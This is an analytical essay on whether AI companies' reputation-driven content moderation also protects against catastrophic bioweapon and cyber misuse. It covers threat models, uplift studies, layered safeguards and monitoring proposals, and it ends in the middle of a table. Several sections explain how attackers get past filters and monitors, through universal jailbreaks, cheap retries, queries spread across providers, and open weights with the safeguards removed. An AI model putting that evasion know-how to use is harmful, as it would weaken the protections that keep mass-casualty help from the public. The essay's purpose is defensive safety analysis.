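# Whether content moderation driven by reputation also prevents catastrophic misuse of AI

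## Two kinds of harm and what it would mean for protection to carry over

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to prevent two broad kinds of misuse. Most misuse is of a kind familiar from the rest of the internet: sexual images of children or of real people, hateful text, scams, harassment, and conversations that push someone towards self-harm. The other kind, which is far rarer, is help with a biological weapon or with a cyberattack big enough to do damage on a national scale. The companies have worked for years on preventing the familiar kind, but it is an open question how much that work also protects against the rare kind.

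### Trust and safety

Trust and safety is the usual name for the teams and systems that online companies use to find and act on harmful content and abusive accounts. Content moderation is the part that judges content against rules and removes or blocks what breaks them. The term "trust and safety" took hold between 1999 and 2010, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a primer from the field's professional association, TSPA. eBay adopted the term early, using "trust" to mean users' trust in each other and in the company, and "safety" to mean keeping users from harm.

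Almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. The first teams dealt mostly with fraud, spam, phishing and malware. The surge of public posts on social media then turned moderation into a department, with policy writers, reviewers, specialists in particular kinds of abuse and, later, automated detection. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) drew on 43 practitioners from five areas that give a fair idea of the field's present range: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

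Trust and safety work has always had a commercial side. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, traces eBay's version of it to corporate pressures as the firm grew from a startup into a public company. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Trust and Safety's Blindspots*, examine an industry glossary that includes "protect brand safety" in its definition of the field. They argue that platforms banned much more speech than the law required, in part because advertisers did not want their names next to it. This doesn't make the people who do the work cynical, and some of it, above all the work on child abuse material, is subject to criminal law. But much of it is driven by reputation, because the harm happens every day, it is visible to anyone who sees a screenshot, and the public blames the company almost at once.

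AI companies took both methods and people from content moderation. INSEAD Knowledge notes that OpenAI hired trust-and-safety experts to attack its system (a practice called red-teaming) before it released ChatGPT. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety staff describes the job as fifteen years of moderation dilemmas arriving all at once.

Some moderation methods did not carry over from social networks to chatbots. Moderators on social networks had learned to watch behaviour, such as how fast and in what pattern a post spread, because detectors that looked only at words and images were easy to fool. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one human in it, so there is no resharing to watch. The company can still use signals from the account, but it depends much more on the content itself.

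Blame also became more direct as generative platforms began creating content, which earlier platforms had only distributed. Tech Coalition's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* stresses this shift in responsibility. When a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, his mother sued the company, and a federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product. The case settled in early 2026.

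### Catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or very large economic damage, especially through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Efforts to prevent it grew out of different fields from content moderation, namely computer security and biosecurity, which aims to keep dangerous organisms and the knowledge of how to make them from people who would misuse them.

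The careers of two people who now write about AI risk show the distance. Antonina Vykhrest worked on digital safety at TikTok and on human rights policy at the Council of Europe. Steph Guerra trained as a cancer biologist, moved into pandemic prevention at the White House and then built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security problems, as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). (Vykhrest is now a fellow at a French AI safety centre, so the two worlds do meet.)

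AI companies base this work on frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names capabilities that could enable extreme harm and commits to extra safeguards once a model reaches them. The frameworks focus on the most severe and large-scale risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry body, accordingly limits "misuse" to catastrophic cases such as building and releasing a bioweapon.

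For some time, the frameworks required little of the safeguards because the companies maintained that their models lacked dangerous abilities. In mid-2025, according to the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each began to say that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. From then on, the claim that these models were safe depended on the safeguards.

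Cyber capabilities have since improved quickly. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

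The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks on their own. Testing without safeguards is informative here because it measures the capabilities that safeguards now have to block.

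David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, but that science and government were "unprepared" for the threats (*Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, September 2026).

### The layers of a safeguard system

A safeguard is any measure that keeps users from getting harmful help from a model. Developers use several together, some inside the model and some around it.

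Refusal training shapes the model itself before release. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and of good answers to harmless requests, then reward it for responses that human or AI judges prefer. The model learns to refuse, but it largely keeps the knowledge and abilities it would need to answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that exploits this to get answers its safeguards should block.

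Classifiers flag harmful requests or answers. They are either separate models or small detectors that read the main model's internal states, and they don't depend on the main model's willingness to refuse. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss a project that looks harmful only as a whole, and an overly sensitive one blocks legitimate scientists.

Account monitoring covers longer stretches of time. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who systematically gathers the information needed to build a weapon without any single prompt triggering a filter. The company can warn, restrict or ban such a user. It is hard to define a suspicious pattern that doesn't also describe a diligent graduate student, and to look for it without violating users' privacy.

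Access controls determine who gets which capabilities. A company may release a model in stages, verify identities, or run a trusted-access scheme that gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such schemes. Anthropic also routes most biology and chemistry requests sent to its leading model, Fable, to an older model that it considers safer in those fields.

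In practice the layers overlap, because monitoring can affect what a model refuses. For example, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

Stacking safeguards helps partly because one layer can catch what another misses. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same requests. Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for guardrails with "uncorrelated failure modes". This matters when reusing trust-and-safety work, because layers built from the same rules and training examples are likely to miss the same requests.

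The whole stack also assumes that the company runs the model. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove the safeguards, and no one can monitor the copies. AISI describes the loss as permanent. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

### Four things that might carry over

Transfer here means that work to prevent one kind of misuse also protects against another. It could happen in four different ways, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

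Moderation software logs conversations, trains classifiers, queues cases for human review and links accounts that belong to the same person. Little of this depends on whether the content is about a scam or a pathogen, so tools built for one make it easier to guard against the other. But a review queue doesn't protect anyone from bioweapons until someone sets it to flag conversations about biology and staffs it with reviewers who can judge what they are reading.

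Of the ways protection might carry over, only learned model behaviour would require no extra effort. If learning to decline requests for hateful text also makes a model more likely to decline a request about weapons, it protects against both harms, even if no one intended it to. Researchers can test whether models generalise like this.

Staff practice is what staff know how to do, such as drafting a rule that a thousand reviewers will apply the same way, handling an incident at night, or recognising how abusers behave after a ban. It carries over only if staff move between teams, or at least talk to each other. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) found persistent organisational and cultural silos even between trust and safety and the closely related field of responsible AI, which use different vocabularies and classify harm differently.

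A large trust-and-safety budget may pay for infrastructure that the team working to prevent weapons misuse can use for free, or it may take funds and engineers that team needed. This funding is also unreliable. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at the big platforms under political pressure, and protection that depends on a reputational budget could shrink along with it.

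### Same pipeline, or a different job

On one view, the same pipeline serves both kinds of harm, and only the text of the rules changes. Someone writes a policy and collects examples of what it allows and prohibits. Engineers train the model to refuse prohibited requests, train a classifier on similar material, watch for repeat offenders and pay people to attack the resulting system. None of these steps is specific to hate speech or to viruses. Some classifiers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, already learn from a written document that defines permitted and restricted content, so covering a new harm with them means writing a new document and training again. The frontier frameworks also list general-purpose measures, such as refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs. AISI's blog index lists work on abuse material, fraud, biology and cyberattacks, along with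 a study of how well computer security's system for reporting vulnerabilities suits AI safeguards.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) grants that the possible harms of advanced AI differ in kind from those of social media. But she argues from the history of social media platforms, which learned slowly and painfully to build in safety before launch, prepare for harms nobody predicted and share intelligence with rivals. In her view, AI developers have no time to relearn these lessons. One could go further and argue that everyday abuse exposes a safeguard's weak spots daily, because it brings many real opponents. A safeguard built only for bioweapons might not face a real attacker until the one occasion when failure would be catastrophic.

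The opposing view is that most of the difficulty lies in the rule text, and that changing it changes nearly everything that depends on it, including the threat. A moderation team succeeds by making abuse rarer. When a scam gets through, someone loses money and the team learns from the case, but missing a single case involving a pandemic agent could allow the whole catastrophe.

The content also differs. A slur is usually recognisable on the page, but the information behind a bioweapon also goes into antidotes and vaccines, as Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Financial Times. This dual use leaves a classifier trained on offensiveness with few cues. Evaluation differs too, because a platform can count user reports and takedowns, but in biology "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", as Guerra put it in the same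 article.

The AI Lab Watch post offers some evidence for this side, though it never discusses trust and safety. It describes protection against biological misuse as resting on classifiers that block dangerous outputs and security that prevents theft of the model's parameters. In 2025, it found that the four companies differed widely. Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them. All four ran consumer chatbots and had to deal with everyday abuse, but this had not brought their protection against biological misuse to the same level. The comparison is rough because a company can protect well and disclose little.

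François and colleagues observe that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk is often a key motive for putting safety measures in place. But a bioweapon that nobody has built yet produces no screenshots or lawsuits to damage a company's reputation. A company could therefore spend heavily on safety and see its embarrassing incidents fall year after year, yet have little protection against the worst outcome and no sign of this in its own figures.

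If the pipeline matters most, developers that handle everyday abuse well should also handle weapons requests well with modest extra work. If the differences between the two kinds of harm matter more, an outsider should be able to infer very little about how a developer handles weapons requests from its good record on everyday abuse.

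## Threat models: who attacks, how often, and how the harm adds up

Whether content moderation driven by reputation also prevents catastrophic misuse depends partly on who is trying to get past it. Security engineers start from a threat model, which describes the attackers, their goals, their resources and how they could do damage. Everyday abuse and catastrophic misuse have very different threat models.

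### The attackers

Everyday abuse comes from many people, most of whom have little at stake in any one request. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may try a few prompts and give up. A scammer wants thousands of convincing messages at a low price and will switch tools if the first becomes a nuisance to use. Modest friction probably deters a good share of both groups.

People who might attempt a biological attack are far fewer, and their means vary enormously. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts them into five levels. The lowest is one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree, a basic home set-up and between $10,000 and $1 million. The highest is a world-class team with up to $10 billion and probably the backing of a state. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, falls in between, having spent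 about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction.

AI would help lone actors, organised groups, states and insiders in different ways, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can turn the same information into action. States gain less relative to what they already have, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more in absolute terms. Insiders are difficult for AI companies to deal with because they can get around identity checks and monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) distinguishes between diffusion risk and amplification risk, and notes that having both makes it hard to design a single approach to governance.

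The defences also depend on the attacker. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, found that limits on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources. A state can often get around such limits, so the report proposes deterrence instead.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, examined whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater danger. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones and that power raises the chance of success at each step. When an attack takes many steps, the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

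If AI removes steps of an attack, or makes several of them easy, it could change who the main threat is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand amateurs each have a 10% chance at every step, and one well-funded programme has a 90% chance. Over ten steps, the programme succeeds about 35% of the time, while the chance that at least one amateur succeeds is about one in ten million. Over three steps, the programme's chance rises to 73%, but the amateurs would average one success among them.

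### What experiments show about uplift

Uplift is how much further an attacker gets with a model than with the tools and information they already had. Experimenters usually measure it by giving one group AI and another only the internet. Early experiments found little evidence of uplift. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant advantage, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in how viable people's attack plans were.

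Later models helped much more with work on paper. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

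In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found something similar on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

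Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The models came from companies that had moderated everyday content for years, so this is some evidence that such moderation doesn't automatically carry over to preventing catastrophic misuse. The evidence isn't strong, because most of what the participants needed also has legitimate uses and a company might reasonably choose to allow it.

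Laboratory results were different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and half had the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

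Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect and doesn't show that AI was useless. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. But the models often gave wrong answers on the most technical design task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

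Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but so far mainly affects digital work. They also warn against comparing these estimates directly, because answering questions, writing a protocol and keeping cells alive are different tasks.

The trials also used models that are now old. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described a model that outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But Anthropic judged that a later and stronger model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR objects in its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that much of this judgement depends on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

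### Materials, skill and motive

Sceptics of AI biological risk doubt that information was ever the main obstacle to building biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, draws on history to emphasise tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot fully write down. For example, the Soviet Union sent detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff needed the original scientists to come and work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions.

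She argues that AI instructions are more of the same explicit information. A novice can't tell when they are wrong, and even correct ones don't confer laboratory skill. They also tend to concern the first stage, producing a dangerous organism. Turning it into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different expertise and carries a new risk that contamination will ruin the work. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* likens laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, trades that people learn by apprenticeship.

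Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. If AI raised the chance at three of those steps to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%, which is still low but nearly six times the original risk. So a sceptic can be right that most attempts would fail, and an AI company can still have reason to worry about its contribution.

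Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, think the sceptics overstate the skill barrier by treating very different skills as one. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and can learn to carry out a documented procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but the paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. More than half of each group taught themselves to grow cells to the required standard, but 94% of all participants did not finish the core sequence in eight weeks.

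Getting the materials is a separate obstacle. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks calls synthetic DNA the clearest place to intervene, because it is the only item an attacker would buy that points to a particular virus. The same researcher thinks stronger safeguards on leading chatbots would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. The AI tools that matter most for designing viruses are specialised ones that cost far less to build and that chatbot companies don't control.

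Attacks also require a motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, but biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to do terrorism. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that a biological weapon is hard to time, aim and control, so even people set on violence tend to choose something else.

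Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a different lesson from the rarity of past attacks. If the world has been safe because few people have both the skill and the wish to kill, then a tool that supplies the skill removes that protection. The past record can't settle whether attacks will stay rare, because it comes from a time when the skill and the wish seldom went together.

Righetti considered the risk from lone actors and very small groups if AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters estimated a somewhat smaller rise in the yearly chance, from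 0.1% to 0.6%.

The ranges are very wide (0.15% to 13% a year for Righetti's higher figure), and the number of people who would attempt an attack is largely a guess, but his model gives a sense of scale. It assumes that one release in five grows into an epidemic, so his central figures imply a release about once in 130 years without the AI help and once in 20 years with it. At those rates, a company that checks its safeguards by counting real attacks would learn almost nothing over any period it cares about.

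### When harm adds up and when one success is enough

The figures in the next few examples are illustrative. Suppose scammers send 100,000 requests to a model and its safeguards block all but 5,000. If each request would have done about the same damage, the safeguards have prevented about 95% of the harm. Some scammers will retry or go elsewhere, but each improvement in the filter still reduces the damage roughly in proportion, and the company can fix the remaining failures as it finds them.

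Now suppose that 20 people independently try to get help with a catastrophic attack, and that the same filter leaves each with a 5% chance of success. If *p* is each person's chance and *n* is the number of people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which here is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Halving *p* only lowers this to 40%. To get it below 1%, the company would need to cut *p* a hundredfold, from 5% to about 0.05%.

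Better filters reduce the expected number of catastrophes in proportion, just as they do for scams. Halving *p* cuts the expected number of successful attacks from one to a half, but an expected half a pandemic is still unacceptable. A biosecurity team with a 95% block rate, which a fraud team would be proud of, is more likely than not to let an attack through.

This calculation treats an attack as a single request, which is too pessimistic if the attacker needs a lot of help. Suppose the attack requires ten separate answers, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Even with 20 attackers, the risk is negligible.

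That result depends almost entirely on treating the ten answers as independent. They aren't independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests, because the trick that got the first answer will probably get the other nine. If each attacker has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance of getting all ten answers is back to about 5%, and the chance that at least one of 20 attackers succeeds is back to 64%. If one attacker shares the jailbreak, the others can use it without finding their own.

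Defenders fear universal jailbreaks more than the occasional bad answer, because a single bad answer about biology may be worth little to someone who needs weeks of help. With hateful text, one bad answer is already a complete failure, and a user can post a screenshot of it. A test that counts bad answers one at a time therefore suits everyday moderation better than catastrophic misuse. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a company can't assume that its own has none.

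Retries also invalidate the ten-answer calculation. Someone who can ask again without penalty needs about 20 attempts on average for each answer, or 200 for all ten. A program could make that many in minutes. The filter protects against a long project only if something stops the attacker from retrying.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

One way to deal with a rare danger is to flag everything suspicious and investigate it. How well this works depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that the detector is meant to catch.

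Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Its classifier catches 99% of such attempts and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. On most days it will catch all ten, but it will also raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 5,000 will be real.

If fraud makes up 0.1% of conversations, there are 100,000 cases a day, and an equally accurate fraud classifier catches 99,000 of them. It still raises about 50,000 false alarms, so about two in three of its flags are correct.

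| Illustrative daily figures | Weapons | Fraud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
| Real cases | 10 | 100,000 |
| Real cases caught | about 10 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.02% | about 66% |

A company can therefore act more drastically on a flag for fraud than on one for weapons. It could suspend accounts automatically for fraud and reverse the mistakes on appeal, though a third of the suspensions would be wrong. If it did the same for weapons, nearly everyone it suspended would be innocent, and many would presumably be biologists. Refusing to answer is less drastic than suspending an account, and wrongly refusing one conversation in 2,000 might be tolerable, even if the refusals mostly affect people in a few professions.

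If a second detector checked the 50,000 false alarms and wrongly confirmed 1% of them, human experts would have about 500 to read each day, which a small team could manage. This again depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both react to the names of viruses, the second will confirm most of what the first flagged.

### Making retries expensive

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the most developed argument that imperfect filters can be enough. It was written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models. It accepts that people will jailbreak models and proposes catching those attempting catastrophic misuse before they finish.

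Redwood Research assumes that would-be bioterrorists are a small team without top expertise, and that they need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds or possibly thousands of queries. In its proposal, an AI company would remove the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offer it through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price. Its customers would have to prove their identity to use that service, for example with a passport. Several different models would monitor the queries and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious. The company would permanently ban anyone it caught seeking help with bioterrorism or trying to jailbreak the model, and would refer suspected terrorists to the FBI.

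Monitors can miss most harmful queries and still catch nearly every attacker who needs to make many of them. Suppose experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a skilled attacker's query has just a 5% chance of being among them. A single query will probably go undetected. But the chance of making 100 queries without detection is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the company catches 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

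The separate service also eases the false-alarm problem. If it handled a million queries a day (a hypothetical figure), reviewing 0.1% of them would mean reading 1,000, and the reviewers would know who sent each one.

Redwood Research considers the objection that many people might attempt misuse. If each of 200 attackers has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. Redwood answers that the AI company would have to act long before that many people had tried. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable. This works only if it catches the first few attackers, which is likely if it has a 99.4% chance of catching each one.

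The number of queries an attacker needs is a more serious uncertainty, and the post acknowledges in a footnote that its conclusion might depend on this number. Some threats might need only 1 to 30 very good answers. At a 5% chance of detection per query, the company would catch about 40% of attackers who needed ten. Better models could make attackers harder to catch if each answer gives more useful help, because attackers would then need fewer queries.

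A jailbreak that fooled the main model and all the monitors together would also defeat the scheme, because the 5% chances would no longer be independent. Redwood Research hopes to prevent this by showing some monitors only the question, others only the answer, and others a paraphrase. An attacker would also have few chances to experiment before a ban. The company would hire teams of biologists and AI experts to check that they would very probably be caught before getting through even 50 varied queries.

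Someone banned by one company can go to another. Homeland Security Newswire reports RAND's point that activity spread across several providers may look ambiguous to each of them and suspicious only when combined. None of this applies to open-weight models, as Redwood Research says, because their users have no account to lose.

Fraud teams already run much of what these systems require. Using them against biological misuse also takes subject experts and a willingness to make users show a passport, a requirement that would be hard to justify for ordinary chat.

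### Why cybercrime gets a different treatment

Redwood Research treats cybercrime separately because the harm builds up differently. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. Unless AI becomes vastly better than they are, its main effect is to make hacking labour cheaper, and the damage grows with the amount of work the AI does. Redwood suggests that keeping criminal queries below 100,000 might be enough to keep damage under $100 million. In biology, a few hundred queries could be too many. A filter for cybercrime can therefore be less reliable than one for biology, as can a filter for scams.

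In other respects cybercrime is harder to police. A company can remove virology from its main model without ruining it for most customers, but the ability to attack software is closely tied to the ability to write it. The company therefore has to monitor its main service, where monitoring must be cheap and verifying every user's identity may be impractical. Redwood Research suggests having weaker models check all traffic and people read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. Without verified identities, banned users may be able to return. In that case, the company would estimate the total damage and require identity checks if the damage passed a set limit.

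On this account, everyday moderation should carry over better to ordinary cybercrime than to bioterrorism, because there are many attackers, they want money, and the company sees enough cases to learn from. But the post explicitly assumed that AI would contribute mainly by lowering costs, and the Astra models' success against AISI's Zero Energy network casts doubt on that. If a model can do the same to a hospital or a power company, one successful session may be enough for a disaster, and an allowance of 100,000 criminal queries would no longer make sense. The same safeguards would then have to handle both many small crimes, whose harm adds up like that of fraud, and a few attacks that need to be assessed more like bioterrorism.

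## Writing the rules: offensive content and dangerous help

Before a filter can block anything, someone has to write down what it should block. A company that wants to treat petty cybercrime differently from an attack on a power grid needs rules that distinguish the two. Trust-and-safety teams have a lot of experience writing such rules, and TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* calls policy development a core practice of the field. Their method works well when reviewers can find the harm in the content itself, but less well when the harm depends on how much the content would help someone cause harm.

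### How a moderation rule gets made

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. More than 21,000 of the words in Meta's policy are about how to apply the rules, rather than what they prohibit or why.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draft a content policy so that different readers apply it in the same way. The drafters define the harm, list what breaks the rule, list the exceptions and add borderline examples. A ban on "offensive content about protected groups" leaves readers to decide for themselves what is offensive. Banning calls for violence works better if the policy defines violence and names the groups.

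The team then tested each draft by having a language model reword it without changing its meaning and an automated system label the same content under both versions. Where the labels differed, the wording was probably unclear, so the team read those cases and revised the draft. They repeated this until agreement between the two sets of labels was above 0.9, where 1 means the sets are identical.

Other teams measure agreement between people. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts, with two researchers judging each post separately and a third settling disagreements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

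κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 2% of posts would agree on about 96% of all posts, but their kappa would be zero. The Bluesky reviewers had a kappa of 0.81, which is high.

Clear rules also help AI models. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models the detailed enforcement rules in addition to short descriptions of each label, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their verdicts were closer to the human ones.

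Known images of child sexual abuse are the easiest case. A platform computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and compares it with a catalogue of fingerprints of files that reviewers have confirmed as abuse material. A match justifies removal regardless of who uploaded the file or why. Companies can also share the fingerprints without sharing the images. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that such lists don't account for context, and that automated tools can miss known material that has been subtly altered. Matching works poorly for dangerous instructions because the same instructions can be worded in countless ways.

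### When the harm lies in the help

Bluesky's moderation service mainly uses nine labels, including nudity, graphic media, threats and rudeness. Each describes something a reviewer can point to in a post. None would fit a polite, well-informed question about growing a virus, even though that question might be much more dangerous than a rude or graphic post.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine designer and someone planning harm might need the answer. The right response depends on who is asking and why, but a user may invent a reassuring explanation.

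Even work with an obviously dangerous substance can be legitimate. Anthropic gives two examples in its account of its biology safeguards: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Chakrabarti and colleagues got consistent labels partly by excluding from their policies any criterion that required a reviewer to check whether a claim was true or to infer what its author intended. A rule about dangerous help can't avoid these questions. An answer's uplift depends on whether it is correct and on what the user could have found elsewhere, and whether that uplift matters depends on what the user means to do with it.

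Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence that they are right here. With hate speech, the written policy largely determines the right answer, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could train their model on both strict and lenient policies without deciding which was wiser. But whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on the policy. Ten generalists with a perfect kappa might all wrongly pass a paragraph that a virologist would recognise as the hard part of the procedure.

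Companies therefore need virologists and security engineers to write the rules and judge the difficult cases. When Anthropic revised its biology rules in the summer of 2026, it consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the document that its classifier learns from, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the results. Every step would be familiar to a content moderation team, which supports the view that the moderation pipeline also works for dangerous help, though the experts who make the judgements have to come from other fields.

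Examples of what to block can also be hard to share. Majumdar and colleagues share their collection of posts only through controlled access because it contains explicit and graphic material. In biology, the most informative examples would be correct answers to dangerous questions, so a good collection of them would partly be a manual for causing harm. A company can't give such a collection to a large contract workforce or publish it for outsiders to check.

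### Anthropic's rules for cyber requests

Anthropic has published unusually specific rules for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The rules divide requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block |
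| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
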